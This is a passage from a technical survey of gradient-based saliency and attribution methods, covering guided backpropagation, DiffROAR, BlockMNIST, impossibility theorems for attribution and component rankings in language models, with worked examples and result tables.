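All four methods follow what Zheng and colleagues call a negative filtering rule. At each layer, such a rule deletes some terms from the ordinary backward step, and the deletion must increase the inner product between the backward signal and the layer's inputs. In the ordinary step, an active unit with weights $w$ and backward signal $R_j$ passes down $R_j w$, whose inner product with the layer's inputs $a$ is $R_j\,(w^\top a)$. Because the unit is active, $w^\top a$ is positive, so the term is negative exactly when $R_j$ is negative. The backward ReLU in guided backpropagation removes these negative terms. In the z+ rule, the inputs and signals are never negative, so only negative weights can produce negative terms, and the rule removes those weights. DeconvNet does not fit the definition in a network without pooling,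 because it also passes signals through inactive units, whose terms are negative.

In the five-unit network with the input $(1,1)$, the effect looks like this:

| Map | Value | Inner product with the input | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, class A | (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.71 |
| Guided backpropagation, class A | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Plain gradient, class B | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Guided backpropagation, class B | (2, 2) | 4 | 1 |

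Nie and colleagues proved image recovery for guided backpropagation. The first theorem extends their result to every negative filtering rule, and requires only that the random weights are equally likely to point in any direction.

The second theorem covers the dependence between layers in deeper networks. If the units' weight vectors are at right angles to each other and equally long, a backward signal proportional to the units' outputs gives a map at least as well aligned with the input as a signal of independent random values does. Suppose two units have the weights $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.6,-0.8)$ and the input is $(2,1)$. Their outputs are 2.2 and 0.4. Weighting each unit by its output gives $2.2\,(0.8,0.6)+0.4\,(0.6,-0.8)=(2,1)$, the input itself. Weighting both equally gives $(1.4,-0.2)$, with an alignment of 0.82. A layer that aligns the signal with its own inputs therefore helps align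 it with the inputs of the layer below.

The first layer of VGG-16 can't meet the condition exactly, because it has 64 filters with 27 weights each and at most 27 such vectors can be at right angles to each other. Zheng and colleagues argue that random vectors nearly meet it when they have many entries, and their measurements on a randomly weighted VGG-16 support this. The trained VGG-16 meets it less well, because its weight vectors are more similar to each other and differ more in length. They give this as part of the reason its maps are less aligned with the image.

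### Four experiments on alignment

Zheng and colleagues used a method they call cascade substitution to test whether alignment builds up over the layers. They started with the plain gradient and replaced its rule with a modified one in the top layer, then in the top two, and so on down to the pixels. The alignment of the final map rose with the number of layers replaced for guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z+ rule, in both trained and random networks. Starting from a layer's activations, without any signal from above, gave better alignment than any of the three.

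The next experiment compared three kinds of random weights. Normally distributed weights and weights spread evenly over a ring favour no direction. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 favour some directions, because they fill a square, which extends further towards its corners. Zheng and colleagues predicted that the ring would do as well as the normal distribution and that the square would do worse. They found this for every method, and the square visibly distorted the colours.

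The prediction came true, but the theory for one layer does not seem to explain the size of the effect. For a patch $(1,0.5)$ and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the average active filter points along $(0.229,0.083)$, which has an alignment of 0.99 with the patch. The loss of alignment must therefore accumulate over many layers or have another cause.

In a third experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested the rank-1 convergence explanation. They reasoned that if every backward signal ends up in the same direction, no change to the upper layers should affect the map. They set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomizing them. In the dense layer they kept the connections from only 0.25% of the inputs, and in the convolutional layers they kept only the first row and column of each filter. The maps lost much of their content, whereas random weights left them nearly intact. So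 the maps are insensitive to randomization, but not to every change in the upper layers.

This usefully corrects loose statements that the maps "do not depend" on the upper layers, but it is less of a problem for Sixt and colleagues than Zheng and colleagues suggest. VGG-16's first dense layer has 25,088 inputs, and 0.25% of them is about 63, scattered over the 49 positions of the last convolutional grid. A backward signal that starts from so few places can reach only parts of the image. The convergence theorem excludes matrices with empty columns, and convergence in convolutional layers happens locally, so a patchy map is compatible with the theorem.

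The last experiment tests the explanation of Binder and colleagues, who had pointed to large activations. Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass of a trained VGG-16 from the strongest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from the weakest 10% of the nonzero ones. The resulting maps differed noticeably in the lower layers, but in the upper layers the difference vanished and both resembled the original map. Large activations are therefore not necessary to produce the map. This result does not refute Binder and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the forward pass, but it makes the theorem a weaker explanation of why guided backpropagation maps survive randomization.

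It also makes the maps harder to defend, because a map that is the same for a layer's strongest and weakest units does not show which units mattered.

### Whether alignment explains a class

A random network has learned nothing about cats or dogs, yet its guided backpropagation map aligns better with the photograph than a trained network's map does. High alignment therefore can't be a sign that a network used the information for a decision. The useful information is in which parts of the image disappear from the map after training. In Zheng and colleagues' examples, the map of a trained VGG-16 lost the leaves and branches around a bird but kept the bird's edges. When they started from the activations of different layers, they also found that colour disappeared in the lower layers and background in the upper ones. The maps are a reasonable way to find out what a network's layers filter out.

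The five-unit network is a counterexample to the stronger description, "used in the decision". Guided backpropagation marks $x_2$ for both classes, although the effects of $x_2$ cancel after the hidden layer and do not change either score. Both maps are also perfectly aligned with the input. The better a map is aligned with the input, the less it can vary with the class, since only one direction has an alignment of 1.

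Zheng and colleagues offer two applications as evidence that the maps bear on decisions. In one, they follow a photograph of a loupe, which the network mistook for a tub, through the layers. In higher layers, colour and background faded while a drain and a human figure became more prominent. They see this as the source of the error. But these pictures are computed from a layer's activations, without any class score. They would have been the same if the network had answered "loupe", and the viewer supplies the link between the drain and the tub.

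In the other, they rescale a guided backpropagation map to the range of the input, feed it back into the network and measure how much the contributions to the class score change. A value of 1 means no change. They did this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 that was 92.47% accurate. The values formed two clusters, and the network was more often right on images in the higher cluster, where the map alone was enough to reproduce the decision. The measure separated right from wrong answers better than a version that removed low-scoring pixels.

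They also planted backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network give the answer an attacker chose. The map was enough to reproduce the attacked decision for two kinds of trigger, BadNet and Dynamic, but not for two others, InputAware and WaNet.

These results suggest that the map often preserves what the network needs to repeat its answer. The original photograph would do this perfectly, with a value of exactly 1, without being an explanation. To show that a map explains a class, one would have to make maps for two classes of the same image, feed each to the network, and check whether its output moves towards the class the map was made for. Zheng and colleagues do not report this experiment, and their theory predicts that a well-aligned method would fail it because its two maps would be nearly identical.

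## Whether the plain gradient shows what a network has learned (2018–2026)

The plain gradient passes the parameter and class sensitivity tests that guided backpropagation fails, but almost by construction, so passing them does not make it a safe choice. The map is the derivative of a function that depends on the weights and the class, and changing a function normally changes its derivative. Nie and colleagues proved that even in a network with random weights, the maps for two classes are close to unrelated noise, so they differ.

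Since 2020, researchers have tested whether the plain gradient shows what a trained network has learned, using several stricter standards. The results depend heavily on the standard and on how the network was trained.

### Adding the same function to every class score

One possible standard is that two networks that always make the same predictions should get the same maps. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that the plain gradient of a class score does not meet it. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every class score, so that $\tilde S_c=S_c+g$. Then

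$$\tilde P_c=\frac{e^{S_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k+g}}=\frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}}=P_c,\qquad \nabla\tilde S_c=\nabla S_c+\nabla g$$

The factor $e^g$ cancels, so the new network gives every image the same probabilities as the old one. But every plain gradient map shifts by $\nabla g$, which can be anything.

In the toy network from the first section, the scores of classes A and B were −1 and 2, with gradients $(1,-3)$ and $(0,2)$. Adding $100x_1$ to both scores has the following effect:

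| | Original network | After adding $100x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of class B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gradient of A's score | (1, −3) | (101, −3) |
| Gradient of B's score | (0, 2) | (100, 2) |
| Gradient of A's score minus B's score | (1, −5) | (1, −5) |
| Gradient of B's log-probability | (−0.05, 0.24) | (−0.05, 0.24) |

After scaling, the altered network's maps for the two classes are almost identical. A large shared term can therefore make even the plain gradient insensitive to the class without changing any predictions.

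The last two rows of the table show two ways to remove the shared term $g$. It cancels in the difference between two scores, since $\nabla(S_A+g)-\nabla(S_B+g)=\nabla S_A-\nabla S_B$. It also cancels in the gradient of a log-probability, $\nabla S_c-\sum_k P_k\nabla S_k$, because the probabilities add up to one, so the sum contains exactly one $\nabla g$. Simonyan and colleagues had avoided probabilities because the probability of one class depends on the scores of the others, but that dependence is an advantage when explaining a choice between classes.

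The two remedies have different weaknesses. When the network is almost certain of a class, the gradient of that class's log-probability is close to zero, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise left over from training can then dominate it. In a network with only two classes, the log-probability gradients of the two classes point in exactly opposite directions, so their maps look identical when only absolute values are shown. The gradient of the difference between two class scores does not shrink when the network is confident, but the user has to choose which class to compare with.

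Neither remedy works for a function that fluctuates very quickly. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a tiny wave, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative with respect to a single pixel can change by 10. The derivative is still correct, but it poorly predicts how the loss responds to a pixel change large enough to see.

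The argument about the shared term shows only what is possible. In gradient descent on the usual classification loss, the updates to the last-layer weights add up to zero over the classes, so the average of the class weight vectors stays at its random starting value. With 1,000 classes, this average is small compared with the individual vectors. A large shared term is therefore unlikely to arise by accident, although someone could add one on purpose to disguise a network's maps.

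### Why the maps often look sensible

If nothing forces the plain gradient to resemble the object, the resemblance needs an explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed to read a class score as the logarithm of an unnormalized probability density over images of that class. If all classes are equally common, the plain gradient is then

$$\nabla S_c(x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid c)$$

The plain gradient shows how to change the image so that it becomes more typical of class $c$, according to the classifier's implicit model of images. Researchers have suggested that the maps look sensible when this model resembles the real distribution of images.

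To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. One version used score matching, which pulls the implicit model towards the real images, and another pushed it away from them. A third penalized large gradients. They then generated images from each network by repeatedly changing an input to raise a class score, and counted how often a separate classifier recognized the intended class.

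| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Pushed away from real images | 74.87% | 16.40% |

They also set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average pixel value and measured each network's accuracy on the result. Accuracy fell least for the networks with score matching or the gradient penalty, and most for the network they had pushed away from real images.

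This result alone could mean that the better networks were less sensitive to missing pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to remove, but always measured the accuracy of the ordinary network. The gradients of the score-matched and penalized networks did better than the ordinary network's own gradients. This is good evidence that those networks' gradients identify unimportant parts of an image more reliably. It also means that a map can do well on the test without coming from the network it is supposed to explain, so the test partly measures knowledge about photographs.

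The shared term $g$ also affects occlusion tests that measure the fall in a class score, because adding $g$ to every score changes the result by the fall in $g$. The 2015 comparison that ranked DeconvNet above the plain gradient measured class scores. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy instead. They also advise practitioners to avoid gradients of class scores, or at least to use them only with networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty.

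### DiffROAR

Most people who use the plain gradient assume that pixels with large derivatives matter more to the prediction than pixels with small ones. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* using DiffROAR, a method that builds on remove-and-retrain (ROAR). ROAR avoids the main problem of occlusion tests by training a new network on the altered images.

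The procedure starts with a trained network, which ranks the pixels of every training and test image by the size of the derivative of the predicted class's score. For some fraction $k$, Shah and colleagues made one copy of the data that keeps only the top $k$ of the pixels in each image and another that keeps only the bottom $k$, setting the rest to zero. They then trained a new network of the same design on each copy:

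$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy with the top } k-\text{accuracy with the bottom } k$$

If a new network reaches 60% accuracy with the top tenth of the pixels and 45% with the bottom tenth, the result is 15 percentage points. A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative result means the pixels with small derivatives hold more usable information about the class than those with large ones.

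Shah and colleagues ran the test on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with 80,000 images in ten broad categories. They averaged five runs for every setting.

| Ordinary network | Data | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden dense layers | SVHN | Positive |
| Two hidden dense layers | Fashion MNIST | About the same as a random ranking |
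| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | Negative when $k$ is below 40% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-10 | Negative when $k$ is below 40% |

The results for three other convolutional networks were roughly −5, 2 and 1 points at $k=20\%$. Taking the gradient of the loss instead of the class score did not help, as the result was still negative on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 for $k$ below 30%. Using the log-probability solves the problem of the shared term, but it therefore does not make the largest derivatives mark the most informative pixels.

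Adversarial training changed the results considerably. This procedure alters each training image slightly, within a fixed budget, in the way that most increases the network's error, and trains the network on the altered image. Adversarially trained networks had positive DiffROAR values at every fraction below 100%, and a larger budget increased these values further. On SVHN at $k=10\%$, these networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than ordinary networks. The three extra convolutional networks rose to about 15 points at $k=20\%$.

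In DiffROAR, a map counts as showing what the network has learned if a new network can recover the label from the pixels the map ranks highest. This test is indirect, because the new network may use information that the original ignored. The pattern of deleted pixels may itself reveal the class, since the ranking depends on the original network's prediction. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes both networks learn the same features, and that it fails when every pixel carries the same information, since then no ranking is better than another. Filling the deleted pixels with random noise instead of zeros did not change the results on CIFAR-10.

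### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues avoided relying on a second network by building a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which pixels mattered. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square pattern of lines, which is the same for both classes.

A dense network and a ResNet-18 both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the square pattern left their predictions unchanged for almost every image, so the networks were using only the digit. Their plain gradient maps still highlighted both the digit and the square pattern. After adversarial training, both networks' maps highlighted only the digit.

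Shah, Jain and Netrapalli attribute this to what they call feature leakage. A digit can appear in either position, so the network has to respond to digits in both, and the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. They tested this explanation by putting the digit on top in every image. The plain gradients of ordinary networks then marked only the digit. These networks did not respond to digits in the lower block, and their accuracy fell to about 55% on images with the digit at the bottom.

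They also tested whether the stray highlights were noise left over from the random starting weights. Across the four photographic data sets, the gradients were at least ten times larger after training than before, and the two sets of values were uncorrelated. The plain gradient of a trained network is therefore unlikely to be mostly noise from its starting weights.

The same leakage can occur in a simpler setting. Suppose an image has ten pixels, exactly one of the first five is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and all others are zero. The score $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$ classifies these images perfectly. For the image with $x_3=1$, its gradient is 1 at each of the first five pixels and zero at the last five. The map correctly shows where evidence can appear, but not where it is in this image. Shah and colleagues proved that this can also happen in a network with one hidden layer of unlimited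 width. Training, if it converges, leads such a network to a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes, and at least one such classifier has gradients of equal size at all the places where the signal could be. The proof does not rule out other maximum-margin classifiers without leakage, but when Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-pixel images, the gradients leaked as predicted.

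The leaked values are correct derivatives, because raising $x_1$ from zero would raise the score, but $x_1$ contributed nothing to the score of this image. Multiplying the gradient by the input would fix the ten-pixel example, where the irrelevant pixels are zero, but not BlockMNIST, where the square pattern is not blank. Integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also leaked on BlockMNIST, and none leaked after adversarial training.

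Adversarial training is therefore the most consistent remedy in these experiments, but it produces a different network, which is less accurate on ordinary images. The new network's maps can't explain decisions that an ordinary network has already made.

### What complete and linear methods can't reveal

Integrated gradients and SHAP were supposed to be more reliable than the plain gradient because they satisfy formal conditions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines two of these conditions, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if the values it assigns to an input's features add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of functions of one feature each, the value it assigns to a feature depends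 only on that feature's function.

They wanted to know whether such values show what happens when someone changes one input. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, and a doctor might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. By this standard, a map reflects what the model has learned if it lets the user answer such questions better than by guessing.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that interest the user, as a black image does for most purposes. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere, which is true of ReLU networks if they are large enough. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any value a method could assign, some model has that behaviour and receives that value.

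Two models that each take a single input show why. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A is $f(x)=x$. Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 at $x=0.5$, then falls with slope −1 to 1 at $x=1$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method must give the input an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in the input raises A's output and lowers B's. The plain gradient distinguishes the two models because it is 1 for A and −1 for B.

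Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a user who decides between two possible behaviours from the method's values. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of detecting the second behaviour across all the models that have it. Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly keeping the first. For any complete and linear method, and any way of using its values,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

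Someone who ignores the map and flips a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which is already as good as this limit allows.

The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, but not the plain gradient or guided backpropagation, whose values do not add up to a change in the output. In the five-unit network, the guided backpropagation map for class A adds up to 2, but the score changes by −1, from 0 for a blank input to −1. LRP is not complete in this sense either, because it has no baseline. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, which is broader than the result it proves.

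The theorem also concerns the worst case over all models of a type, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at average performance. For curves $ax^n-x$ with random $a$, the sign of the attribution from any complete and linear method was wrong about the direction of the output between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets and varied one input at a time. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. On simple tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better.

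For images, all the methods, including the plain gradient, were comparable to guessing. This is consistent with the proof that the gradient correctly detects whether a sufficiently small change affects the output, because the experiment changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Results were similar for limits from 1% to 50%. Smilkov and colleagues observed that the derivatives fluctuate over tiny distances, so they would be of little use for changes of that size. One pixel also has very little effect on a photograph's classification, so the result is weaker evidence about whole regions.

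Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model on many altered inputs, which answers the question directly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead proposes assigning values to groups of inputs. It proves that ordinary attribution fails on even very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that grouped values can represent these functions.

### Image classifiers in 2026

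In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM on artificial images whose relevant pixels were known. Katakam also tested new methods based on the average gradient outer product (AGOP), which use the squared derivative at each pixel, averaged over the training images. One version multiplies the plain gradient by the square root of this average, which suppresses pixels that the network seldom uses. Another shows the average itself, so it gives the same map for every image.

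The first benchmark was a version of XAI-TRIS with pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, in which a four-pixel shape determines the class. The networks had 234 parameters and were 80% to 94% accurate. The second was adapted from CLEVR-XAI, a set of rendered scenes with metal and rubber objects. A ResNet-18 identified the more common material in each scene with 91.5% accuracy. Each score below is the area where the brightest part of a map overlaps the correct pixels, divided by the total area the two cover.

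| Map | Shape added at a fixed place | Shape multiplied into the background | Shape moves and rotates | CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.130 |
| Plain gradient | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.124 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.540 | 0.109 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.242 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.113 | 0.014 | 0.098 | 0.129 |
| AGOP times gradient | 0.314 | 0.204 | 0.233 | 0.129 |
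| AGOP alone | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.080 | 0.149 |

The plain gradient beat a random map on the three small tasks and fell slightly below it on the rendered scenes. Katakam reports that the AGOP-weighted gradient beat integrated gradients by 18% on those scenes, but both also scored below the random map. However, the plain gradient's brightest pixel fell on an object in 28% of the scenes, compared with 16% for a random map. An occlusion test gave the plain gradient, integrated gradients and the random map the same results to three decimal places.

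In this test, a map reflects what the network has learned if it covers the pixels that define the correct answer. That assumes the network uses all of those pixels and nothing else, which good accuracy makes plausible but does not prove. High overlap also doesn't guarantee that a map explains a particular image. AGOP by itself can't explain any particular image, yet it had the second-highest overlap on the rendered scenes, probably because the objects tend to appear in similar places. It failed when the shape moved.

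Katakam also ran a task in which the class depended on a combination of pixels and no pixel was informative alone. No method did well on it. In versions with a misleading background, the networks were only about 50% accurate and all the maps were close to random, as one would expect if the networks had learned little. The study computed every map for the predicted class and did not include guided backpropagation, so it does not test class sensitivity or compare the plain gradient with a backward ReLU.

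### Language models

Researchers now use gradients to find which internal parts of a language model produced an answer. Most of these models are transformers, in which attention heads move information between positions in a text and dense blocks, called MLPs, process each position. The explanation is a ranking of heads and blocks instead of a map of pixels.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to produce this ranking on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of tasks and models. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each test uses a pair of prompts with different correct answers, such as two sums. The model runs on the first prompt while the researchers replace every component outside the top $k$ with its value from the second. They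 then measure the score of the first prompt's answer minus the score of the second's.

Suppose the difference in scores is 4 with no replacements and −4 when everything is replaced. If keeping only the top tenth of the components gives 2, the faithfulness is $(2+4)/(4+4)=0.75$. By this test, a ranking reflects what the model has learned if its top few components are enough to reproduce the answer. The test avoids two weaknesses of the image tests, because a term shared by all the scores cancels in the difference and the replacement values come from a real prompt instead of a grey square.

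The basic gradient method in this comparison is a version of gradient times input. It multiplies the derivative of the score difference by the amount the component's value differs between the two prompts:

$$s_H=\big(h(b)-h(s)\big)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H}$$

Here $\ell$ is the score difference, and $h(b)$ and $h(s)$ are the values of component $H$ for the two prompts. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the path from one prompt to the other. AttnLRP, GIM and RelP change the backward rules for parts of a transformer. The comparison does not include the bare derivative.

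Arora and colleagues count AttnLRP among the strong existing methods. Its rankings resembled those from replacing one component at a time and measuring the effect, which requires a separate run of the model for each component. The gradient methods that performed poorly ranked the attention heads similarly but the MLP blocks differently. So a modified backward pass can be better than an unmodified one. This is consistent with the results for guided backpropagation, because a modified rule doesn't have to discard negative signals, and the score difference already contrasts two answers.

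Unmodified gradients also did well on one measure. The benchmark's main score averages faithfulness over sets containing 0.1% to 100% of the components. Large sets dominate this average, and even a random ordering of the components scores about 0.25. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure that gives more weight to small sets and counts how often the first answer still scores higher. On this measure, integrated gradients came close to their own method and beat it for some types of component.

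Their method, MAttr, had the best main score. It learns the ranking by gradient descent, training on randomly chosen values of $k$ to preserve the original answer, which is close to what the benchmark measures. Its first training step is equivalent to applying the gradient formula above to a partly replaced model, and later steps correct the ranking. Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem about complete and linear methods does not apply to MAttr, because it learns an order instead of values with a fixed total, and because it optimizes the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. But its ranking describes a whole task, so it does not show which components mattered for a particular prompt.
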